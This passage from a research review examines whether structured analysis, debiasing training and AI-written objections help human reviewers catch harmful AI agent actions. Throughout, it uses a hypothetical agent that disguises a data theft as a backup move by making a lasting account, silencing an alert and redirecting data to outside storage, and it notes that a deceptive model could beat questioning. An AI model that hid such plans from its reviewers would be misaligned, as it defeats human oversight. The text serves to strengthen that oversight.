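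Cheikes and colleagues based their experiment on an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. Participants weighed whether a crewman had rammed the bags of gunpowder into the gun too hard, static electricity had set them off, or the gun captain had planted a device to kill himself and others. A reviewer of the backup job faces a similar choice between a mistake and a theft.

The 24 participants worked for a large research company, and half of them had experience as intelligence analysts. The researchers randomly assigned 12 of them to read a tutorial on ACH and fill in a matrix as they went. Everyone read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches, and after each batch they divided 100 points among the three causes. Ramming and sabotage looked strongest at first, but the researchers judged that static electricity had the least evidence against it by the end.

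Someone following ACH should therefore have switched to static electricity. Average confidence in that cause rose from 23 to 32 points in the ACH group and fell from 30 to 29 in the other group, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Both groups still gave ramming the most points on average. They may have had good reason, because participants didn't always agree with the researchers about what the evidence showed.

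Participants tended to give new evidence more weight when it supported a cause they already favoured, and ACH did seem to reduce this bias in those who had never worked as analysts. In that group, the correlation between confidence in a cause and ratings of the next batch of evidence was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, which was not a significant difference.

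If this pattern is real, ACH might help ordinary users who approve an agent's actions more than it helps security specialists. But each of these four groups had only five or seven people. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment couldn't show whether ACH made anyone more accurate.

Lehner and the same colleagues published this experiment again in 2008, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence. Dhami and colleagues point out that some people in the comparison group already knew ACH and may have used it. Another early study had no comparison group because all nine groups of students used ACH. In an early study of 27 junior engineers, ACH users did not consistently do better than people using other techniques.

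### Fifty analysts and a captured man

Testing accuracy requires a problem with a known answer. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave one to 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of the analysts to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it on the problem. The other half could tackle the problem however they liked. The researchers reported the accuracy of the analysts' judgments in 2018, and Dhami and colleagues examined the same analysts' written working in 2019.

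Analysts read about a man captured in an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned 12 facts about him, such as which languages he spoke and whether he had a job, and how common each one was in each tribe. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, assuming that the 12 facts were independent. The man most likely belonged to the tribe with 30% of the population, with a probability of 46%.

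| Measure | Used ACH | Used any method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each fact was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance. Random guessing would find the most likely tribe a quarter of the time, so both groups did poorly. This made it harder to detect a difference between them. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but both groups' totals were far higher, as support theory predicts when people judge several possibilities separately.

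The last two differences were statistically significant. Heuer's steps don't tell analysts how to use base rates, and only three people in the ACH group used them. Someone who ignored all 12 facts and repeated each tribe's share of the population would have had an average error of 9.5 points, less than half of either group's, though they would have picked the wrong tribe as the most likely. Reviewers of agents could make the same mistake, since almost every backup job is honest.

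More encouragingly, ACH made analysts much better at recognising which facts were informative (last row). A reviewer needs the same skill to see that the owner of the storage location is worth checking and the configuration file is not. ACH users were also more thorough. Twenty-three of the 25 considered all 12 facts, compared with 17 in the other group, and 15 tested how their conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong, compared with one in the other group.

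But recognising informative facts didn't make the ACH group more accurate. Analysts in the comparison group who judged the facts well also tended to give better probabilities, but there was almost no such link among ACH users. Mandel and colleagues speculate that ACH makes analysts look at one piece of evidence at a time and then gives them only a crude count to combine it. A reviewer might avoid this problem by using the matrix only to choose what to look up.

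Analysts also had trouble following the method. Only five of the 25 followed Heuer's recommendation to count just the evidence against each tribe, while 19 also counted the evidence in favour. Nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. In the comparison group, all 16 analysts whose working the researchers could check reached a conclusion that matched their working. Fourteen untrained analysts drew an ACH-style matrix without being told to, so the experiment partly compared one matrix with another.

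The results therefore show how ACH performs after half a day's training. Someone who carried it out perfectly might do better, but few companies would train the people who approve agents' actions for more than half a day.

### When the evidence is uncertain

Real analysts rarely have exact percentages, and some of their sources lie. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith that tested the version of ACH the UK government taught its analysts, using a scenario based on intelligence about Iraqi weapons. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence swayed participants. The possibility of deception had the most influence on what participants found credible.

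Karvetski and Mandel asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases contained a background check and claims from two informants, with official ratings of how far to trust them. Participants had said beforehand what probability they would attach to each rating. The cases had no true answer, but the researchers could use these probabilities to work out what each person should have concluded by their own standards.

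ACH users came no closer to those conclusions than people who used no set technique. Both groups were much too cautious. After the researchers corrected for totals above 100%, participants' probabilities averaged only 13 percentage points from 50%, while their own assessments of the evidence implied 33.

ACH users were also slightly less consistent. The cases formed three mirror-image pairs, in which the evidence for a gang member in one case was the evidence for a street artist in the other. Probabilities that should have been the same differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 points without it, and the increase was of borderline statistical significance.

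ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. Claims that a participant considered no better than a coin toss still had about 30% as much effect on the matrix as claims from a perfectly reliable source. Karvetski and Mandel warn that three such unreliable sources could cancel out one reliable source. They didn't collect these ratings from the group that didn't use ACH, so the problem may not be specific to ACH.

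Something similar could happen with an agent's explanations. A reviewer might decide that the name "company-backup-2" proves nothing about a storage location, since anyone could have chosen it, and still mark the name as inconsistent with theft. Several reassuring names and comments could then outweigh the one important fact.

### Turning the matrix round

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the standard layout of an ACH matrix, with the hypotheses across the top, reduces confirmation bias. The 161 participants, staff and students at a British university, received two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Some saw the standard matrix, some saw one with a row for each hypothesis, and the rest read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

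In the main task, hypothesis A came out ahead if people counted only the evidence in favour, and hypothesis B came out ahead if they took account of the evidence against. People who chose A probably showed confirmation bias. With the standard matrix, 62% chose A, slightly fewer than the 67% who did after reading plain text. With the matrix turned round, only 39% chose A.

Dhami and colleagues suggest that a row for each hypothesis is easier to use because people can deal with one hypothesis at a time. With the standard matrix, they have to keep track of every hypothesis as they move down the evidence. The researchers also note that people's eyes move more easily from side to side than up and down. Turned round, the three facts that the reviewer looked up about the backup job would look like this:

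| Hypothesis | An outside company owns the storage | The silenced alert watches for large transfers | The new account can write only to the backup folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct move | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Honest mistake | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Theft | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

A reviewer who reads across the first row immediately sees both problems with the innocent explanation. The change takes almost no effort with only a few facts, but a log of 300 entries would need 300 columns, so someone would first have to pick out the important entries.

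The finding rests on one choice in one task, and nobody has yet reported a replication. Participants didn't build the matrix or decide what went into it, so the experiment tested how people read a table rather than ACH as a whole. Neither hypothesis was really true, so the result shows less bias but not greater accuracy. The layout also made no difference to how often participants revised their choice when the researchers changed how credible the evidence was. In all three groups, about three-quarters of those who had first chosen A switched to B.

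Professionals may already have less of this bias. In a second study, Dhami and colleagues gave the standard matrix to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on evidence in favour and 15% only on evidence against. They also averaged 2.3 out of 3 on a short test of whether people resist tempting wrong answers, compared with 0.5 for the British participants, so they may have needed less help from the layout.

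Among the Dutch participants who weighed both sides, 98% changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Of the nine who relied on evidence against a hypothesis, as ACH prescribes, only three changed theirs. Nine people are too few to reject the rule, but the result is a reason not to train reviewers to disregard evidence in an agent's favour.

### A matrix for expert witnesses

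People who want an agent to finish its job have a reason to judge its actions harmless. Otzipka and Volbert tested whether ACH helps people resist similar pressure. Their 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess whether a witness statement is credible. Each played an expert witness hired by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court in a case of suspected child sexual abuse. Participants learned through a phone call and a letter what the client hoped to hear.

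Everyone then read the same ambiguous file. The 86 people in the ACH group listed the facts they thought relevant and rated each one against three hypotheses: the abuse happened, the accusation was a deliberate lie, or somebody had influenced the alleged victim's account. The other 73 followed the German courts' rule that experts must consider alternative hypotheses, but did not use a matrix.

ACH made no significant difference to how credible participants found the allegations. The average rating was about 26 out of 100 with ACH and 24 without it. The client made no significant difference either, so there was little bias for ACH to correct.

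The client did affect which evidence participants found most compelling. The researchers scored each person's choices from −1 (all favoured the defence) to +1 (all favoured the alleged victim's side). People hired by the defence scored significantly lower than people hired by the alleged victim's lawyer, and ACH did not significantly change the scores. Among those hired by the defence, the average was −0.94 with ACH and −0.80 without it, so their choices were more one-sided with ACH, though this could be chance.

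Otzipka and Volbert suggest that ACH may help people structure a biased assessment instead of correcting it, because it has no clear rules for weighing evidence. In this experiment, participants also chose which facts went into the matrix. A reviewer who wants the backup moved could likewise list the four reasonable steps, leave out the fact that the restore test is missing, and produce a tidy argument for approval.

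This was a demanding test of the matrix, because the comparison group also had to consider alternatives. The matrix added nothing detectable to that practice, and the test can't show whether the practice itself is useful. The case had no correct answer, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy. They had planned for 206 participants but couldn't find enough qualified people, so they might have missed a small benefit.

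Participants were also new to ACH and took about half an hour on average. More training might have helped, although a pilot study found no extra benefit from a practice case with feedback. Otzipka and Volbert also report that in their 2025 study, ACH did not help people recognise diagnostic evidence. This finding casts some doubt on the most encouraging result from the 50 British analysts.

In a study by Maegherman and colleagues, summarised by Dhami and colleagues, 191 law students chose what to investigate about a suspect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate them, and the two groups reached similar views on the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

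### What the experiments leave untested

Several of the differences favoured people who weren't using ACH, so a large benefit seems unlikely. But many of the samples were small, and the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. Supporters of ACH can also fairly object that it has never had a full trial, since participants learned it from an emailed tutorial, a half-day course or a single slide.

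A better objection is that the researchers usually supplied the hypotheses and all the evidence. The tribe problem named all four tribes, but a reviewer has to think of theft unprompted and may never do so. Most of these experiments also left out the parts of ACH that seem most useful against a disguised plan, which are listing hypotheses with colleagues and looking for evidence outside the log. The exceptions aren't encouraging, since ACH didn't consistently help the junior engineers think of hypotheses, and it didn't change what the law students chose to investigate.

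ACH might help with a messy problem even if it doesn't help with a neat one, though Dhami and colleagues argued in 2019 that there is no reason to expect this. ACH reduces exact percentages to a few rough grades, so it is least suited to problems stated in percentages. It might do better with a long log and no percentages, where the matrix would at least spare the reviewer from remembering everything. The battleship experiment, with its 60 pieces of evidence, came closest to these conditions, and its results were mixed.

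A modified version of ACH might also work better. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 20 students, some of whom used ACH with added prompts to state their premises and ask critical questions about them. Those students made their assumptions more explicit than students using ordinary ACH, but it is unclear whether the prompts would make anyone more accurate.

ACH leaves a record of how someone reached a decision, even if it doesn't improve the decision. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial issues when analysts want an "audit trail". If the backup turned out to be a theft, the matrix might show that the reviewer knew an outside company owned the storage and had marked this as consistent with a correct move. A colleague who read the matrix before the approval could have challenged that entry.

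The record is only useful if it reflects the reviewer's real reasons, but nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that their own matrix didn't support. A colleague could notice such a mismatch, though none of these experiments tested whether having a second person read the matrix catches more mistakes. For most jobs, a short note of which facts the reviewer checked and what they found might be nearly as useful.

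### Correcting and averaging the estimates

Two simple calculations made the 50 analysts' estimates more accurate, which ACH had failed to do. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, estimates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts reduced it further to 9 points, and averaging those of only three analysts gave most of that improvement.

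These gains are less impressive than they sound. Giving each tribe a 25% chance would have produced an error of 13.5 points, lower than the average analyst's error even after the adjustment. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because the averages settle at about 25% for each tribe. But averaging the analysts' estimates also improved their ranking of the tribes from most to least likely, and averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts' estimates must have contained some information.

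ACH may make averaging analysts' estimates less effective. In another experiment, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, mock analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Averages of their earlier estimates were more accurate than averages of their later ones, and the gap widened as more analysts were included.

A company could try both calculations when several people review a high-stakes change. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent is moving the backup correctly, a 20% chance of an honest mistake and a 10% chance of theft. These add up to 120%, so dividing each by 1.2 gives 75%, about 17% and about 8%. If only one job in 1,000 is a theft and the reviewer has found nothing unusual, 8% is far too high. Rescaling the estimates doesn't supply a missing base rate, so reviewers need at least a rough one before they estimate.

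Averaging can also give too little weight to a reviewer who knows something the others don't. The tribe problem couldn't show this because all 50 analysts had the same facts. Suppose one of three reviewers has discovered that an outside company owns the storage and puts the chance of theft at 40%, while the other two haven't checked and say 1%. The average is 14%, but the other two would probably change their estimates if they knew who owned the storage. It would be better for the three to write down their estimates separately, tell each other what they have checked, and then estimate again before averaging.

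## Can the habit be trained, and does it last on the job?

The analysts who learned ACH had instructions to use it on the problem in front of them, and the people who wrote reasons against their own answers were following instructions on a form. A reviewer who took a course in March and approves a storage location in June has no such reminder. Unlike a prompt, training has to change later judgments, including ones that don't look like a test.

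Training therefore raises two questions that a prompt doesn't. One is retention, or how much of an improvement remains after weeks or months. The other is transfer, or whether a trained skill carries over to tasks unlike those used in training. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports that people in early training programmes got better at the kind of problem they had practised, but often not at new ones, unless the training was as long as a statistics course or they knew they were being tested.

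The newer studies involve students, volunteers and risk analysts, so they too apply to agent reviewers only by analogy.

### A detective game and a video

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues compared two kinds of training for a US government agency that funds intelligence research. One was a 30-minute video about three biases: the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character rather than their situation, the belief that one is less biased than other people, and confirmation bias. A narrator defined each bias, actors demonstrated it, and the video suggested ways to avoid it.

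The other was a computer game that took about an hour. The player looks for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tend to bring out the same three biases. After each level, experts explain the biases. The player also learns how biased their own decisions were and does practice problems with immediate feedback.

The game taught three ways of testing a belief. The first was to test a rule such as "if P, then Q" by looking for P without Q. A reviewer could apply this to the rule "if the agent is moving the backup, the data goes to storage the company controls" by checking whether the data goes anywhere else. The second was to change only the factor being tested. In one problem, a cake turned out well with margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. To find out whether the honey was responsible, players should bake the cake with sugar and keep the margarine and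 brown flour. The third was to ask questions that could show a belief is wrong. Someone who suspects a person is an extravert should ask questions that would reveal an introvert.

In the first experiment, 243 people completed the training and 196 took another test eight weeks later. The table shows how far their bias fell, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

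| Training | Confirmation bias, straight away | Confirmation bias, after 8 weeks | All three biases, straight away | All three biases, after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.09 | 0.58 | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| Video | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The game's effect on confirmation bias had roughly halved after two months but was still larger than the video's. A second experiment used a new game and video about three other biases, including anchoring. Their overall effects were almost the same, about 1.75 immediately afterwards and a little over 1 after 12 weeks.

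Everyone in these experiments received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from practice at taking the tests. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes another study in which people who watched an unrelated video also became less biased over eight weeks, though less so than people who played the games. Because both groups took the same tests, the difference between them is a more trustworthy measure of the games' effect than the improvement in the game group alone.

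The game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it hadn't covered, which suggests some transfer. But participants were answering psychologists' test questions, which is very different from working through a queue of approval prompts.

Morewedge and colleagues also tested how well people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. The group that watched the video and the group that played the game both began at about 35 out of 100. Straight after the training, the video group scored 69 and the game group scored 59, yet the video had done less to reduce people's own bias. Recognising confirmation bias seems to be a different skill from avoiding it. A company that chooses a course by quizzing its reviewers on bias could easily pick the wrong one.

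### An unannounced decision

Sellier and colleagues tested whether the same game would affect a decision that students had no reason to connect with it. Students at HEC Paris, a business school, signed up for a free session of the game. They also had to solve a business case that wasn't on the syllabus in one of their ordinary classes, with different staff. Of the 290 students analyzed, 182 had played the game before they got the case and 108 had not.

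Each student played the head of a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. The potential winnings favoured racing, and a chart of past engine failures showed no clear link with temperature. A separate chart showed the races without a failure, and only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. A reviewer judging a silenced alert needs to make a similar comparison with jobs in which the agent acted honestly.

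Most trained students still made the wrong choice, which was to race, but fewer did so than untrained students (58.8% compared with 72.2%). The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate. An early copy of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gave the reduction as 29%, but the abstract now gives 19%, which matches the data.

The effect may have lasted for several weeks, but the evidence is thin. Of the students who had played the game within the previous 11 days, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played it 43 to 52 days earlier. This difference could be due to chance, and Sellier and colleagues conclude that the effect had not weakened. But the second group had only 57 students, and the nine-point gap between them and the untrained students could also be due to chance.

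Students picked their own sessions, so the more careful ones might have signed up earlier. Trained students scored slightly higher on a short test of whether people question an intuitive answer. The result held after the researchers allowed for these scores and for students' grades. It also held among the 50 students who played the game within a day before or after the case. In that group, 50% of trained students and 86% of untrained students chose to race. This comparison largely answers the objection, although the group was small and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

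The students' written reasons are less reassuring. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, 1.45 on average compared with 2.07, but they did not give significantly more arguments against it or pay more attention to temperature, the deciding fact. The game seems to have made students less eager to argue for racing rather than better at finding evidence against it. A reviewer with similar training might stop thinking of reasons why a backup needs new storage and still never ask who owns it. Withdrawing was also the cautious choice, so students who had only become warier would have done better at this task too.

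Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students learned a "trick" for testing hypotheses and kept their broader tendency to favour what they already believed. They may be right, but such a trick would still be valuable to a company if its reviewers used it reliably. They also argue that the effect is too small to matter, partly because they misread the 19% as the share of students who showed any transfer. It is the relative fall in the number who chose to race.

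Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis of the data or a direct reply to this criticism. *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024), an article for general readers, acknowledges that most research since 1972 has supported the view that people can't learn to make better decisions.

### Forty minutes with national risk analysts

Professionals might have less to gain from such training, or be less willing to accept it. For *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) recruited 71 people who assess threats such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents for a European government. These 71 were more than half of the country's national risk analysts. The study also included 118 master's students on risk-related courses.

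The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked through the racing case as a group, this time as a lesson rather than a test. Before and after the session, they answered questions designed to reveal confirmation bias. Both sets were completed by 56 analysts and 116 students.

Before the training, analysts showed less confirmation bias than students, even on questions that had nothing to do with national risk. Both groups improved by similar amounts after the training, but analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions on average, and students to more than 45%.

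The researchers didn't measure an untrained group, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the training. Participants had just spent up to 40 minutes on very similar questions, and practice alone may have helped them. Half of each group received the two sets of questions in the opposite order, so an easier second set can't explain the improvement, but practice still could. The researchers also didn't test participants again later, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted. It does give some reason to think experienced people can improve as much as students.

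Heerma van Voss and colleagues also asked participants how biased they thought they were compared with other people. Their answers became slightly more modest after the training, but the participants who became more modest weren't the ones whose confirmation bias fell. Persuading reviewers that they are biased may therefore do little to improve their decisions.

### What the trials show together

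*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of such training in education, with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies whose results could be combined, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

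This is much smaller than the game's immediate effect of 1.09 on confirmation bias. The programmes and tests differed, and a comparison with a control group also removes most of the benefit of practice, which a before-and-after comparison includes. The true effect could be smaller still, because Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that design flaws could have distorted the result. They also found some risk that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and they say it is unclear whether the improvements carry over to decisions outside the classroom.

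Few researchers have tested whether training to reduce bias lasts on the job. Korteling and colleagues screened 52 studies and found only 12 that measured bias at least two weeks after the training. Eleven of these tested games or videos, mostly on the same few biases. Only the HEC Paris experiment met their standard for transfer, which required participants to make a realistic decision outside the training setting without knowing it was a test. They concluded that there was too little evidence to expect training to substantially improve real decisions.

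The remaining study, *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* by Aczel and colleagues, compared two kinds of lesson. One explained various biases and how to avoid them, and the other taught people to spot similarities between situations in which the same bias occurs. Korteling and colleagues report that only the lessons on similarities had a detectable effect four weeks later. That effect was on a combined score for four statistical errors, and no single bias changed significantly. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that showing reviewers several disguised thefts and asking what they have in common may work better than giving them a list of biases.

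### A whole semester of practice

The strongest evidence of lasting change comes from a much longer course. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students who took a critical thinking class with 284 who took other introductory philosophy classes at the same American university.

The class taught five rules, including that money or time a person can't recover is no reason to continue with a plan. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort they have put into it, and students agreed to the rule. For the rest of the semester, they worked on harder cases mixed in with problems about the other rules, so they had to recognise which rule applied. When they missed one, the teacher reminded them of the easy case they had agreed on.

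At the start and end of the semester, students rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (very strong reason). For a faulty argument based on sunk costs, the average rating in the critical thinking class fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the other students stayed at about 5.5. The class also improved on three of the other four rules. Its students still rated sound arguments almost as highly as before, so they had not simply learned to reject every argument.

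Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered new questions. On unrecoverable costs, those who had taken the class gave an average rating of 1.9, and the others gave 4.2. On arguments that treat a correlation as proof of a cause, the averages were 3.4 and 5.0. Students from the class had rated such arguments 2.3 at the end of the semester, so some of the benefit may have faded, although the later questions were different.

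These effects are far larger and longer-lasting than the pooled trials would suggest, and the comparison group makes practice an unlikely explanation. But students chose their own classes, and only 28 of those trained took the final test. The questions also came from the researchers, one of whom had taught the class, and had the same format throughout, so students may have recognised the kind of question and remembered what to do. The study is much stronger evidence of retention than of transfer.

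It also didn't test confirmation bias. Each of the five rules forbids a particular mistake, and a student can follow it using only the facts on the page. A reviewer, however, has to come up with another plan. The closest simple rule for reviewers might be "a step that a thief would also need is no reason to trust the agent". They could practise applying it to dozens of different jobs.

### What a course for reviewers could achieve

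An hour or two of training on bias will probably make reviewers modestly better at exercises like those in the course, and some of that improvement should fade within two months. No one knows whether they would also do better in the approval queue. If they improved as much as the HEC Paris students, a group that used to catch 28 of every 100 disguised thefts would catch 41. That estimate is optimistic, because the students were given the decisive charts, while a reviewer has to find out who owns the storage.

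A better use of the time may be to plant harmful cases in the queue and tell reviewers afterwards how they did. The company could do this safely by changing only the text of a prompt, as in Anthropic's tester study. If a planted case were the last step of a disguised theft, a reviewer who approved it would learn that the storage belonged to an outsider and where they could have checked.

Morewedge and colleagues note that people seem to develop expertise when they get clear feedback and when the thing they are judging happens often. Weather forecasters, for example, judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge. Reviewers of agents have neither advantage, because harmful plans are rare and a theft they approve may never be discovered. In *Change my mind* (2025), the University of Queensland's announcement of the meta-analysis, one of the researchers says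 that people tend to remember only the times they were right. A reviewer who has approved 5,000 actions and heard no complaints could easily conclude that they are good at spotting harmful plans.

Planted cases would also give reviewers examples of theft to remember, which, according to the HyGene model, they need before theft will come to mind. Because reviewers would practise in the same queue as their real work, the skill wouldn't have to transfer as far as it would from a game about a missing neighbour.

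The evidence for feedback is indirect, however. Practice may explain part of the gain after feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study. The detective game, unlike the video, gave feedback and was interactive. It also took twice as long, and any of these differences could have made it more effective. Half of the players in the first experiment played only one of the game's three levels, and the drop in their overall bias didn't differ significantly from the other players', so more practice and feedback may not always help.

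Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted cases rather than the thefts, especially if whoever writes the cases keeps using the same trick. The company would need to vary the harmful plans and include honest jobs that look just as odd, such as a backup that is really moving to rented storage. Reviewers should get feedback on the honest jobs too, so that they learn which facts distinguish them from the harmful ones and don't just refuse anything unusual.

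A company with enough reviewers could test whether the training transfers to the job. It could randomly choose half of them to start the training a few months after the rest, and leave one kind of harmful plan out of the training. Before the second half started, it would add plans of that kind to everyone's queue, unannounced. If the trained reviewers caught them more often than the untrained ones without refusing more legitimate jobs, that would be direct evidence of transfer.

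## Does it help when an AI writes the suspicious reading?

Reviewers who are trained or prompted to consider harmful plans still have to think of those plans themselves. An AI could instead write a short account of how the action might serve a harmful plan and include it in the approval prompt. In experiments, AI-written objections have sometimes stopped people from accepting an AI's wrong answers, but the gains in overall accuracy have been small or uncertain. People may also stop paying attention to objections that keep appearing.

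Participants in these experiments answered difficult questions, diagnosed patients or made decisions in groups. None of them was approving an agent's actions, so the results apply to that task only by analogy.

### Two readings of the backup job

Suppose the agent has asked to schedule the nightly copy, and another AI has read the log. It could write either of these:

| Adversarial reading | Harmless reading |
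|---|---|
| The agent may be preparing a theft. It has found out where the company keeps its data and created an account that will still work after the job ends. It has silenced an alert that might have reported a large transfer. The copy would now send everything to a location that an outsider may control. | The agent is moving the backup, as requested. It read the configuration file to find out what to copy, and it needs an account to save files on the new server. The alert kept firing because the old server has stopped reporting. The copy would now go to the backup's new home. |

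Both readings fit all four steps, but nothing in the log shows that an outsider controls the storage or that the old server explains the alert. A reviewer who simply picks the more convincing paragraph still doesn't know where the data is going.

A company that wants to use AI-written suspicious readings has to decide whether to show reviewers only the accusation or both sides, whether to do so before or after they form an opinion, and whether to do it on every prompt or only some. It also has to choose a model to write the readings, which could be the same one that runs the agent.

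### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues tested the two-sided version on 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four questions, one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and few participants knew enough to choose between them without help.

Participants first chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. Half then read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Everyone questioned the AI in a chat before giving a final answer and probability. The AI was GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. Each participant got four questions, three of which the AI had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that the AI was right most of the time.

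The researchers used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, to measure how far people moved towards the AI's answer. The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. Going from 50% to 73% is a move of about 1 in log-odds, and so is going from 90% to 96%, because both multiply the odds by about 2.7.

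| Measure | Read both arguments | Read neither |
|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the AI's answer (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

A move of 1.07 would take a person from 50% to 74% sure of the AI's answer, and a move of 1.60 would take them to 83%. The arguments therefore made people more cautious about the AI, but not significantly more accurate overall. Neither group beat the 75% they could have scored by always accepting the AI's direct answer. Telling some participants about a possible bonus made no significant difference.

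When the AI was wrong, the arguments did seem to make people more accurate than those who hadn't read them, and the researchers found no matching loss when the AI was right. This is the most encouraging result for agent oversight, because the AI's occasional wrong answer is the closest equivalent to a harmful action. But it comes from an exploratory analysis. A planned test found no significant evidence that the arguments increased people's caution more for wrong answers than for right ones, as they should have if they helped people tell the two apart.

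The group that read both arguments was also worse calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were a poorer guide to the right answers. Recchia and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between people's probabilities and the truth, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Their explanation is that people who hadn't read the arguments trusted the AI more, and the AI was usually right.

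The Brier score would be a poor way to judge reviewers of agents because it would reward trust even more. If one backup job in 1,000 is a theft, a reviewer who is certain every job is legitimate will get an almost perfect score but miss every theft.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the AI's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the AI supported the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive model. A reviewer who questions the agent about its storage location has the same problem and would do better to ask someone else.

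### The accusation on its own

Showing reviewers only the accusation is simpler, but it may make them refuse too many actions. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared three roles for an AI that helps people make decisions: recommending an answer, analysing the options, or acting as a devil's advocate, which argues against a view to test it.

The devil's advocate made people less likely to rely on the AI when it was wrong but more likely to disregard it when it was right, whether the AI performed well or badly overall. The analyser reduced both kinds of mistake when the AI performed badly, but when the AI performed well, people using the analyser disregarded more correct answers than people who received a plain recommendation.

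Showing a pair of readings seems better than showing only the adversarial one, because a pair is closer to the analyser and an adversarial reading alone resembles the devil's advocate. But the analyser also had a drawback when the AI performed well, and agent oversight is more like that condition because nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless.

A pair of readings can also mislead reviewers. In Recchia and colleagues' study, one of the two answers was always right, and the participants had little idea which. A reviewer who sees a theft and a backup move described at equal length may start to treat them as equally likely, although the backup move is hundreds of times more common. The company could print a rough base rate above the two readings, but none of these experiments tested that.

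### When the objection appears

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether objections work better if people see them only when their trust in the AI is high. With advice from a simulated AI, volunteers answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

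Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, write counter-explanations giving one or two reasons the AI's answer might be wrong. Some participants saw them only after rating their trust above 8, some saw them every time, and the rest never did. At moments of high trust, showing counter-explanations only at those moments reduced reliance on wrong answers by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%, compared with never showing them.

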